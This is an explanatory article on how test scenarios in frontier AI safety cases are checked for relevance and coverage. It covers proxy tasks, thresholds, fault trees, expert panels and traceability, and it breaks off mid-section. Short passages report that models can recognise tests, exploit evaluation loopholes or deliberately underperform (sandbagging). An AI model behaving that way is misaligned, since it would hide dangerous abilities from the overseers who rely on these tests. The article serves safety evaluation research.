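# How test scenarios for AI safety arguments are validated for relevance and coverage

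## Why a passed test does not by itself support a safety claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and aviation, railways and carmaking now use it too. Such industries used to show that a product followed a set of design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s brought that approach into question because it did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

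Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have been adapting safety cases to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Much of the evidence in these safety cases comes from tests. A developer assembles a catalogue of test scenarios, runs the model through them, and argues from the results that the model is safe to release. Validating the catalogue means checking that the scenarios are relevant to the danger and that together they cover the situations in which it could arise.

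Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Most practitioners think that safety cases work, while critics complain of false assurance, which an unvalidated catalogue of test scenarios can create.

### The parts of a safety case, in one example

A capture-the-flag exercise is a hacking puzzle that is solved by extracting a string of characters, the flag, hidden in a computer system, so a program can do the scoring. Suppose a developer gives its model forty of these exercises. The model solves two, fewer than a beginner with a search engine does, and the developer concludes that the model cannot help a novice attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid.

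*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full argument of this sort in a notation that names each part. The claim is the statement that the developer wants others to accept, in this case that the model cannot help a novice attacker. The evidence is the score sheet. The argument is the reasoning from the score sheet to the claim, which the developer has not yet given. A defeater is a specific reason why, despite the evidence, the claim might be false or might not follow.

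*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of defeater. Rebutting defeaters count against the claim. For example, an outside team might show a novice breaking into a water plant's controls with the model's help. Undermining defeaters concern the quality of the evidence, as when the scoring program may have rejected correct flags. Undercutting defeaters concern the step from evidence to claim. For example, the scores might be accurate, but student puzzles may have little in common with the ageing software in a power station. Checking relevance and coverage is mostly a search for undercutting defeaters.

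### Substitution and decomposition

The developer's conclusion looks like one inference and contains two. Written out, the reasoning goes:

1. The model failed the exercises (evidence).
2. A model that fails these exercises cannot help a novice find and exploit weaknesses in real infrastructure software (substitution).
3. Finding and exploiting such weaknesses is the only way in which the model could help a novice attack infrastructure (decomposition).
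4. Therefore the model cannot help a novice attack infrastructure (claim).

Substitution is the argument step that lets the exercises stand for the real ability. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which bases its list of argument steps on an analysis of actual safety cases, defines substitution as turning a claim about one object into a claim about an equivalent object. Goemans and colleagues loosen "equivalent" to "similar", which is more accurate here because a puzzle is not equivalent to a real system such as a power station. The exercises are a proxy task that testers can run safely when they cannot test the dangerous ability directly.

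Relevance justifies a substitution. A scenario is relevant to the degree that its result should change one's belief in the safety claim. Relevance can be low because the exercises are so hard that even a dangerous model would fail them, in which case the model's failure is no evidence of safety. It can also be low because the exercises depend on a skill that real attackers rarely need.

Decomposition treats the listed dangers as if they were all the dangers. Each entry on the list is a risk model, which describes who or what causes a harm, by what means, and to whom. The example has only one risk model, in which a novice exploits software weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It omits phishing and malware, though Goemans and colleagues name both among the means of attack. The forty exercises provide no evidence about whether the model writes convincing phishing emails. Decomposition also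 assumes that several risks, each acceptable alone, remain acceptable together.

Safety engineers write assumptions like these down as side-claims so that others can dispute them. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each deductive step use only two elementary rules (join true statements together; from "if A then B" and A, conclude B). With the side-claims stated, the reasoning above needs only these rules, and it is valid. The remaining doubts are about the accuracy of the scores and the truth of the side-claims. More exercises of the same kind will strengthen the evidence but will not make the side-claims more certain.

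Feakins and colleagues go further and object to basing the safety case on tests at release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. This is true, but AI developers have less evidence to rely on besides tests. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. Inspecting the design therefore reveals little about what the finished model will do. A safety case for AI has to rely more on tests than one for aircraft does, so it is more important to check the tests' side-claims.

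### Coverage and completeness

A test scenario is a specified situation, with a task and a scoring rule, in which testers observe the system's behaviour. The scenario catalogue is the set of test scenarios a developer offers as evidence for a safety claim. Coverage is the share of situations in a defined set that the catalogue represents.

Coverage is a share of a total, so a count of tests alone cannot measure it. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) argues that kilometres driven do not measure coverage for automated cars, because a car can always drive another kilometre. Suppose the developer in the hacking example corrects its list to include five means of attack and four kinds of target, which gives twenty combinations. Its forty exercises all concern software weaknesses in one kind of target, so they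 cover only one of the twenty combinations, or 5 per cent. Running four hundred more exercises of the same kind would not raise that figure.

A separate question is whether the defined set is complete, meaning that it leaves out no situations that matter. A catalogue could represent all twenty combinations and still omit a sixth means of attack that nobody listed. Coarse categories can hide such omissions. De Gelder and colleagues observe that "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway" are enough for full coverage, since every moment of driving fits one or the other, even if no scenario includes the path of a nearby car. (They use "completeness" more narrowly, for gaps in what the data and scenarios record.) *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) notes that coverage based on expert-chosen labels cannot reveal a scenario that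 no label describes. For frontier AI, Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about such omissions "perhaps the core challenge".

The operating domain is the natural source for a defined set. It covers the conditions, users, tools and permissions under which the developer intends the system to run. The concept comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Experts have traditionally drawn up the domain by hand, early in development, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). Similarly, a model that is safe with only a chat window may not be safe with a web browser and a command line.

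Researchers disagree about how well the concept of an operating domain applies to general-purpose models. Khlaaf argues that without an operating domain, evaluating these models' risks becomes intractable because they have too many possible uses, and she wants a separate assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and nobody has a procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. Buhl and colleagues do not think a safety case must be limited to one use, since companies release frontier models to many users with open-ended purposes. But an operating domain that broad excludes almost nothing. The cyber template of Goemans and colleagues avoids this problem by listing dangers instead of uses. The list is short enough to test, but the safety argument then depends on the list being complete.

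### When failure is the good result

In most testing, a good result means that the system did the task. A reassuring result is a test outcome that counts in favour of the safety claim. When the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, as in the hacking example, the reassuring result is that the model fails the task.

When a model solves an exercise, it shows that it can, barring a leaked answer or a scoring error, but a failure has many possible explanations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (displaying it). A competent model may perform badly because the testers worded the prompt poorly, withheld a tool or allowed too few attempts, or because it refused. Even without these problems,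 a score needs interpreting, because reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions, as Jo and Wilson (2025) showed in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. That now seems harder to assume. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Recognising a test removes one obstacle to sandbagging, though a model can recognise a test without sandbagging.

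### Ability and behaviour

A safety claim can be about a model's ability, as in "The model cannot help a novice attacker", or about its behaviour, as in "The model will not help a novice attacker who asks". Researchers call the ways a model tends to behave its propensities.

Developers of weaker models can argue for safety solely on the grounds that their models lack dangerous abilities, but this argument is getting harder to make. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. A developer that can no longer claim its model lacks a dangerous ability has to argue from safeguards or from the model's behaviour, and ability test results are not enough to support either argument. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests of what models would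 do if given dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to a model's propensity to act safely.

Ability and propensity are also measured differently. The standard model of ability puts the system's ability θ and the task's difficulty *b* on one scale. The chance of success climbs along an S-shaped curve as θ rises above *b*, so more ability never makes success less likely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that propensities need another model, and illustrates risk aversion with a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50 per cent, and $500 with a probability of 1 per cent. The middle option pays best on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a system can choose badly by being too cautious or not cautious enough. In the newer model, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on, each task has a lower and an upper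 bound instead of a single difficulty, and a system's propensity can be too low or too high for the task.

Validation also differs between ability claims and behaviour claims. For an ability claim, the tester asks whether the tasks resemble the real one and whether anybody tried hard enough to get the model to complete them, since an attacker will try hard and may need only one success. A behaviour claim requires a representative range of situations. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) says a broad measure of propensity is valid only if its results carry over to other situations and other scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). Wording also matters, because the models in *PropensityBench* often avoided risky behaviour only when the cues of harm were explicit. A test made up of plainly sinister requests would therefore make them look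 safer than they are.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* cites evidence that safety training can suppress a model's dangerous outputs without removing its ability to produce them, and that a small amount of further training brings them back. A claim about how a model behaves may therefore fail if its users can retrain it.

### What the comparison with driving can bear

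Researchers in automated driving have been able to define coverage mathematically because their scenarios come from recorded traffic. De Gelder and colleagues extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as a car cutting in ahead, from drone footage of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six locations on German motorways. With a record of what happened on the road and a fixed list of categories, researchers can measure coverage by counting.

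A prompt to a language model can be any text on any subject, and the evaluator has to choose the categories for sorting prompts. Driving also varies endlessly in exact speeds and distances, but a motorway scene contains only a few kinds of elements, and international standards provide labels for them.

Some users of language models are also adversaries. Khlaaf separates safety, which concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, from security, which concerns hostile agents acting on the system. Other drivers generally do not search for the manoeuvre that a car handles worst, so the frequency of a situation in ordinary use is a fair guide to road risk. It is a poor guide to misuse because people who want a model's help with a crime do search for weaknesses, and they can work in the 5 per cent that a catalogue with 95 per cent coverage leaves out.

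A car passes a driving test by behaving well, for example when another vehicle cuts in. The test is not used to show that the car lacks an ability, so coverage methods from driving should carry over more easily to claims about what a model tends to do than to claims about what it cannot do.

### The order of the work

No settled procedure exists for frontier models. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the UK AI Security Institute in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, list how far evaluations generalise as an open problem and say that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for such a system. The questions still have a sensible order, because there is little point in measuring the coverage of scenarios that are irrelevant to the danger, or in calculating with scores that the model earned by recognising that it was being tested.

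1. Derive the scenarios from the safety claim, by way of the risk models.
2. Check their relevance, with specialists and against independently measured outcomes.
3. Measure how much of the known range they cover, and estimate what the range leaves out.
4. Test whether the results reflect how the system behaves in use.
5. Weigh the results, to find how far they support the claim.
6. Decide whether the catalogue is sufficient, and return to the derivation when a new route to harm appears.

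## Tracing the safety claim down to a list of scenarios

A developer can pick test scenarios because they already exist and are easy to run, or because the safety claim needs them. Most published attempts to quantify AI risk seem to start from what is available. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that what researchers quantify depends more on the measurements they have than on which steps in a route to harm matter most.

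Goemans and colleagues' cyber template starts from the safety claim and works down through risk models and proxy tasks to a score. At each step, the developer makes side-claims that need their own evidence.

### Fixing the claim and the operating domain

The template is an argument that the model lacks the dangerous ability even with every safeguard switched off (an inability argument). This wording excludes any test that the model can pass by refusing.

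The top claim is that deploying the model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues don't quantify "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet evaluate quantitative risk thresholds reliably. Barrett and colleagues note that a flat claim of no cyber risk is strong but hard to be confident in, and that it is easier to believe a weaker claim that damage above some sum has at most some probability. Supporting the weaker claim requires converting puzzle scores into damage, though, and researchers have made only early attempts at this, mostly with expert estimates. The template instead defines the danger by skill, and requires that the model not lift an attacker to the level of a more capable class of attacker.

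The developer must also say how it will release the model and show that the tests match that plan. A company cannot recall open weights, which anyone can download and run, so Goemans and colleagues want more foresight in the risk modelling for an open-weight model than for one that users access through the company's servers. The evidence at this step is mostly documents, such as the release plan and the list of tools that users will get. If users will be able to train the model further, the tests must include versions with further training.

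### Choosing the risk models

The template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones, and it relies on tests only for the conventional ones, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer offers monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a way to take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters to this part of the argument: harm may come faster than the monitoring can catch it, and companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

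On the conventional side, a risk model combines an actor, a means and a target. The template has seven classes of actor, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced state that may spend up to $1 billion on an operation. The worked example uses a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security and has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The means is finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (software flaws that let an intruder in), and the target is critical national infrastructure. The AI model gives this person "uplift" if it lets them perform like a cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience.

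Testing every combination of actor, means and target would take a lot of work. Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that if an AI model cannot enable the simplest attacks, it is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

This assumes that a model helps beginners before it helps experts, which may be false. An expert can pick out the one good lead among ten suggestions, while a beginner would waste weeks on the others. A model could therefore help a state without helping the data analyst. Measuring uplift by class of attacker also misses increases in the number of attacks. A criminal who launches a hundred times as many attacks at the same level of skill remains in the same class, and Goemans and colleagues identify this as a gap for further research.

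A developer can justify the selection by citing risk modelling from authoritative outside bodies or by asking outsiders to check its own modelling. Some attack methods are secret for national security reasons, so the template suggests working with national cyber authorities.

### Choosing proxy tasks and thresholds

The worked example splits the attack into finding a flaw and exploiting it, and gives each step its own suite of capture-the-flag exercises. The attack needs both steps, so a model's failure on either suite should be enough reassurance. The developer has to show either that the exercises resemble the real steps or that results on the exercises predict success at those steps. Evidence can include expert judgement, experiments, and prediction tests, in which people forecast how results will carry over to new conditions and then check their forecasts.

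Commercial pressure is a defeater at this step, since an evaluator may prefer tasks that the model does badly on. Choosing how difficult to make a task is another problem. Duvenaud (2024) explained in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about his work with a team at Anthropic, that misleading a person is trivial if the person does not care about the answer and may be close to impossible if the person is an expert. The team did not know which level of expertise a real attacker would have to overcome.

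Deciding whether a score supports the safety claim requires a threshold, which should be based on human performance. If technical non-experts with a search engine solve 4 of the 40 exercises and apprentices solve 14, the developer might set the threshold at 14. Ideally, these baseline figures come from experiments with people of each class, though volunteers may lack a real attacker's motives and constraints. Where nobody has run the experiment, experts estimate how each class would do.

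The developer has to decide whose score to compare with 14. One of the template's sample claims compares the model's own score with the apprentices', but the risk model concerns a non-expert working with the model. If the model alone solves 10 exercises, the pair might solve 16, because the person notices when the model is repeating steps without making progress. The model would then pass the test even though the scenario in the risk model had occurred.

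Thresholds get harder to defend when harm depends on several skills at once. Duvenaud's team tried to say that hacking ability was worrying only above certain levels of planning and social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). After months of work, they felt unable to support these combined thresholds. They turned to four tests of sabotage and calculated thresholds differently. They gathered statistics on single interactions, simulated a year's deployment with hundreds of thousands of interactions, and worked back to a threshold. In the simplest version, a developer that expects 200,000 interactions a year and will tolerate one successful sabotage in that time needs a sabotage rate of at most 1 in 200,000 interactions.

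That calculation treats interactions as separate events. Duvenaud reports a colleague's view that the hard part of a large attack is not striking too early, and statistics on single interactions don't measure that.

### Defining the test setup

The same exercise can give different results depending on who or what attempts it. The template describes fully automated tests, automated tests in which a human may give hints, and experiments in which people work with the model through a chat window. Automated tests matter even when the actor is human, because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent from the model (a program that lets it act over many steps with tools), and the agent might do better than the attacker would by chatting.

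The developer then has to show that the testers tried hard enough for the actor in question. Limited effort may be enough for a novice with a chat window. For a sophisticated attacker, Goemans and colleagues want testers to refine prompts, add tools and train the model on relevant examples until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little improvement. Transcripts and an independent review can support this side-claim. Its weak point is that a state may hold a private database of vulnerabilities to train the model on, which the testers cannot match. A lower threshold leaves some margin for that. The template deals separately with the possibility that the model underperforms deliberately.

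### Side-claims without evidence

Goemans and colleagues mark three side-claims as assumptions for which they offer no evidence:

- Conventional and novel attacks together make up all cyberattacks.
- If the choice of tasks and the thresholds are adequate, the proxy tasks are adequate overall.
- Lack of effort by testers and deliberate underperformance are the only key reasons why a test might understate a model's ability.

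They regard the claim about attacks as true by logic, since conventional and novel are opposites, but their definitions do not cover every attack. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack uses methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has yet used fits neither definition.

The claim about understated ability has a similar gap. Under the template, testers lack effort if they fall short of what the attacker could foreseeably do. If someone discovers an unforeseen way of getting more out of the model a month after release, the score was too low even though the testers did not lack effort and the model did not hold back. For the proxy tasks, Goemans and colleagues mention that skills may interact, so adding up scores could misrepresent real ability. This is arguably a third issue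 besides tasks and thresholds.

None of this invalidates the template, which is presented as a proof of concept. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require every developer to state its assumptions in this way. Developers would publish their assumptions and justifications where publication is safe, outside experts would review them, and development would halt if the justifications were inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would still run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, but would draw no conclusions beyond the tests themselves.

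### When failing a proxy reassures

The most important assumption for relevance may be called the necessity condition. Barnett and Thiergart state it as a requirement that success at the proxy be necessary for success at the dangerous task. The developer wants to argue that a model that can't do the proxy task can't do the dangerous one either, and that inference is valid only if this condition holds. The reverse is not needed, so a model may succeed at the proxy and still be unable to do the dangerous task.

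Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the high-level ability, although they later require, in effect, that failure rule the danger out. Correlation is a weaker property than that. Puzzle scores and attack ability may rise together across many models, but one model may still fail the puzzles and help an attacker in some other way.

An alternative route is the way to test the condition. Consider three ways for the data analyst to get into a water company's control system:

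- **New flaw:** find a flaw that nobody knows about and write code to exploit it.
- **Known flaw:** take attack code that somebody has already published and adapt it to a system that the company has not updated.
- **Stolen password:** trick an employee into revealing a password, and log in.

A model that cannot find new flaws fails the discovery suite, but it might still adapt published code or write a convincing email. Failing that suite therefore rules out only one of the three routes, and the template's rule that failing either suite is enough holds only for the new-flaw route.

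Engineers can do this kind of check with a fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes, joining them with "and" and "or". According to Touzet and colleagues, it helps analysts find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that bring the event about. Each of the three routes above is one such combination. A reviewer can then check the necessity condition by confirming that every combination includes at least one step that the attacker cannot manage alone and that the model also fails. If the attacker already writes good phishing emails, for example, the model's failure at writing them does not help block the attack.

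A developer could correctly object that stolen passwords are outside the risk model, which concerns software flaws. Excluding them makes the condition easier to meet, but the doubt is then about whether the list of risk models is complete, rather than about the proxy task.

Evaluators can also design tasks that leave the route open. Duvenaud's team made the attack surface (the set of places where an attack could succeed) as rich as possible, for instance by using large code bases, so that they did not have to guess the model's strategy. An open task gives better evidence than a puzzle with one solution, because a failure is evidence about every route in the test environment. The environment still limits which routes are tested, since a model can't trick employees if the simulated company has none.

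### Why AI acting on its own is harder

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers can potentially justify the necessity condition for human misuse. Evaluators would need to understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do. This is demanding, but both sides are human, and specialists have studied how such attacks work. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the condition for an AI system acting on its own. The system may find routes that no human would take, and those routes may not require competence at the proxy tasks.

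A person trying to guess their way into a system needs skill to narrow down the guesses. Software that can make a million guesses may need much less of that skill, so it could fail a test of it and still break in. Human baselines also stop being useful, because there is no class of human attacker to compare the software with. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testers would have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, but they do not know how a developer could show that it had done so.

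Their argument is about what could happen, and no experiment supports it. If it is right, though, it applies to more cases of misuse than they allow. A novice who gives an agent a goal and leaves it running gets whatever routes the agent finds, including ones a human wouldn't take. The distinction between misuse and autonomy is clear for a model that only gives advice, but much less clear for an agent.

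### Where the scenarios come from

All of this depends on someone having thought of the routes. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, reports that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. Writing a safety case does not fill this gap, because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, its writer looks for the minimum evidence that makes safety credible. They also cite a long-standing criticism that a persuasive case can hide failure scenarios that nobody examined. They want risk modelling done separately, with its results feeding into the safety case.

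**Threat modelling** starts from an adversary who intends harm and traces the path to the damage. It suits misuse claims best, and the template's risk models are of this kind. It tends to miss accidents, and it can include only attack methods the modellers know about.

**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** starts from the components of a system. For each one, the analyst asks how it could fail, why, and with what effect. The method misses harm that arises while every component works as designed, which is a serious limitation for misuse because a model that answers an attacker's question correctly has not failed in any ordinary sense.

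**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** focuses on control instead. The analyst names the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each process, and asks how each control action could be unsafe. For example, a developer that suspends suspected attackers' accounts might fail to suspend an account, suspend the wrong one, act too late, or lift the suspension too soon. Each possibility suggests a scenario. Mylius argues that this finds causes that unstructured methods may miss, especially in the interactions between safeguards. He also cites a Google pilot, on the reliability of the company's services rather than on AI, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

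STPA scenarios mostly test safeguards, so they support claims about safeguards rather than claims that a model is unable to cause harm. The method also cannot analyse a controller that does not exist. For example, if an attacker runs open weights on a private computer, no one can suspend the attacker's access.

Incident records are useful because they describe real events. Touzet and colleagues say that historical data on AI is lacking and warn that experts may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. Records also omit attacks nobody noticed and abilities that earlier models did not have.

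**Usage data** could come from the monitoring that Goemans and colleagues already ask for. Logs show how real users phrase requests, which a specialist may guess wrongly. They are less useful for finding misuse, because attackers disguise their purpose and may use a copy of the model that sends no logs to the developer. Logs are also a poor guide to what people will ask of the next model, because people stop asking for things the current one does badly.

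Interviews show how organisations plan to use a system. For *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 specialists from the American financial sector and collected six use cases, including reports of suspicious transactions and support for an internal call centre. A language model then expanded these into 107 scenarios in three stages, and researchers reviewed the output after each stage.

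The specialists offered only internal use cases, none of which involved customers. Choong and colleagues suggest that the specialists may have hesitated to discuss customer-facing uses, or that a cautious industry avoids them. Either way, a catalogue based on these interviews would omit customers, the people the specialists were most anxious not to harm. Expanding the catalogue to 107 scenarios could not fix this, because they all elaborate the same six use cases, so the total reflects detail more than breadth.

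A **formal ontology** is a machine-readable description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) uses one to generate scenarios for an invented public-health chatbot during a measles outbreak. It adds the facts of a real outbreak to an existing ontology of infectious disease with over 800 classes of concept. Software then generates the scenarios and discards contradictory ones so that an expert doesn't spend time on them.

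An ontology can only produce situations that its concepts and rules allow. For example, Hollek and colleagues would block as a contradiction a person who is immune to measles but has had neither the vaccine nor the disease. Many newborns are in this position because they carry antibodies from their mothers for some months. The chatbot should respond well to a parent who asks whether to take a newborn on a bus. Hollek and colleagues acknowledge that experts still have to judge whether the ontology is the right model of the field.

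For a claim about misuse, threat modelling with a fault tree is probably the best starting point, because it links each scenario to the harm. Interviews, usage data and ontologies start from ordinary use, so somebody has to add that link afterwards. They are still worth consulting for situations the threat modellers missed.

### A traceability table

Traceability means a reviewer can follow each scenario up to the claim and each part of the claim down to a scenario. Hollek and colleagues borrow the idea from systems engineering. In their scheme, a broad requirement ("do not increase transmission risk") breaks down into acceptance criteria specific enough to check against a single response, such as asking about vaccination when the user has not mentioned it. Each criterion leads to a probe (the prompt), the evidence (the response) and an attestation, in which an expert records the outcome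 and judges whether the evidence was sufficient and the criteria appropriate. The developer may not count a criterion as covered unless someone can trace it to an attested outcome.

The table below adapts this to the claim that a model cannot raise a technical non-expert to an apprentice's level of skill in attacking critical infrastructure. All three scenarios are invented.

| Scenario | Risk model | Step it stands for | Baseline needed | What the reassuring result supports |
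|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a planted flaw in the login code of a water-pump controller | Non-expert exploits software flaws in infrastructure | Finding a new flaw | Non-experts and apprentices, each with a search engine | If the model fails, the new-flaw route is blocked. The other routes stay open. |
| Adapt published attack code to an older version of the controller, on an isolated copy | Non-expert exploits software flaws in infrastructure | Exploiting a known flaw | Non-experts and apprentices, each with a search engine | If the model fails, the known-flaw route is blocked. So is the new-flaw route, provided that writing attack code from scratch is at least as hard as adapting it. |
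| Respond to a blunt request to write a computer virus | None | None | None | If the model refuses, nothing in the claim gains support. The claim is about ability, and a refusal is about willingness. |

The virus request only makes this catalogue longer, though it could serve in a separate argument about safeguards. A developer might well include it, because it looks the most like a safety test of the three. Tracing the claim down to the scenarios also shows that none of them covers the stolen password. Even if the model fails both controller exercises, the developer must either add a phishing scenario or narrow the claim to attacks through software flaws.

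## Asking experts whether the scenarios are relevant

A traceability table lists the step of an attack that each scenario stands for, but the entries are the developer's judgements. It takes someone who knows pump controllers to judge whether a flaw planted in one resembles the flaws that intruders exploit. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining expert judgements. The nuclear industry uses it for quantities that nobody can measure directly. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a risk study of five American nuclear plants that took several hundred experts and several years.

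### Running a panel

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Each expert receives the same briefing and, without consulting the others, writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons behind outlying answers, and the experts revise their estimates. This process repeats until the answers converge or the agreed number of rounds is complete. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior panellist to decide the outcome.

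For a catalogue of test scenarios, a defensible version would run as follows:

1. Choose experts for the specific danger. A panel on novices attacking a water company needs people who maintain industrial control systems, people who break into them with the owner's permission, and investigators of past intrusions. At least one member should know what current AI models can do.
2. Give the experts the safety claim and the risk model, and ask each of them to list the scenarios they would test before they see the developer's catalogue.
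3. Have each expert rate the developer's scenarios alone, with a written reason for each rating.
4. Circulate the reasons without names.
5. Ask for the ratings again, and keep both sets.
6. Publish the dissents with the result.

Experts who have just read forty software exercises will tend to suggest another software exercise, so it helps to have them list their own scenarios first, even though this takes time. If four of ten experts independently write down "trick an employee into revealing a password" and the catalogue has no such scenario, the developer has found a gap that rating the existing forty would not have revealed.

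Dissents matter because repeated rounds of rating push panellists towards agreement, and some may change their ratings out of politeness or fatigue. The one panellist in ten who objects may also be the only one who has investigated an attack on a water plant, and an average rating would hide that objection.

### Realism, relevance and implication

An expert who hears only "Is this a good scenario?" may be answering any of three questions, so the panel should get them separately.

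| | Question for the panel | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Could this attacker face this situation? | A rating from 1 to 5 |
| Relevance | If the model failed this task, would you worry less that it could help this attacker? | Essential, useful or unnecessary |
| Implication | If the model can do nothing harder than this task, how likely is this attacker to complete this step? | Lowest, highest and best guess |

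Whether a scenario is realistic, whether it is relevant, and what its results imply are separate questions. The blunt request for a computer virus is realistic, because people do type such things, but it is irrelevant to a claim about ability. A capture-the-flag puzzle is artificial, because water companies don't hide flags on their servers, but it is relevant if the attacker needs the same skill. An exact copy of the company's network could be both realistic and relevant, but the panel would still have to interpret the results. For example, if the model gets in on three attempts out of ten, the panel has to work out what that means for a data analyst who has several weeks and can keep trying.

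### A rubric for scenario quality

Along with their finance scenarios, Choong and colleagues drew up a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready for use. They wrote it for red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers. It has eight categories:

- **Use case relevance and clarity:** whether the sector, the description and the users are well defined.
- **Scenario narrative completeness:** whether testers get enough detail about the system, its users and its boundaries.
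- **Red-teaming objective quality:** whether the objective is concrete, measurable and based on realistic weaknesses.
- **Attacker modelling:** what the scenario assumes about attackers' abilities, motives and constraints.
- **Broader considerations:** which perspectives or scenarios are missing, and how the scenario fits the organisation's security goals.
- **Impact assessment:** the expected benefits and harms, and who experiences them.
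- **Metrics and success criteria:** how testers will measure those benefits and harms.
- **Risk landscape and transparency:** indirect, cascading or hard-to-see risks.

Attacker modelling is probably the rubric's most useful category for a misuse claim, because a scenario written for a skilled criminal is poor evidence about a data analyst. But the rubric mainly checks that a scenario is well made. No category covers whether a result should change anyone's belief in a safety claim, even though one heading includes the word "relevance".

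Many of the rubric's guiding questions are open-ended, such as which risks might be invisible from the evaluator's position, so they would work better for prompting the panel's written reasons than for producing ratings. The rubric is also unfinished, since Choong and colleagues have not formally tested it with specialists or decided whether some categories should count more than others. Both questions listed under red-teaming objectives also appear word for word under use cases, which looks like a mistake.

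### Counting votes on relevance

In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple measure, the content validity ratio, for deciding which items belong in an employment test. Each expert marks an item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. With *N* experts, of whom *n* say "essential", the ratio is:

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

The content validity ratio runs from −1 (no experts call the scenario essential) through 0 (exactly half do) to 1 (all do). If eight of ten experts call a scenario essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6.

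If four experts out of five say "essential", the ratio is 0.6, the same as for eight out of ten, but the evidence is weaker. If the experts chose their answers by coin toss, eight or more out of ten would say "essential" about 5 per cent of the time, and four or more out of five would do so about 19 per cent of the time. A developer should therefore report the panel size along with the ratio.

The ratio also measures only one scenario at a time, so ten near-copies of the same exercise could each score 0.6, although nine of them add little. Because experts vote only on the scenarios they are shown, every scenario in a catalogue could score 1 even if none covered phishing.

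### When 92 per cent agreement is no better than chance

Developers often report how frequently their raters agreed, but this figure can be misleading. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,072 scenarios for testing whether AI agents stay within their authority. In one, an assistant handling building permits faces pressure to close a file while a fire inspection is pending. Human experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of risk. A language model used these as examples to generate 100 more for each kind, of which automated filtering kept 60.

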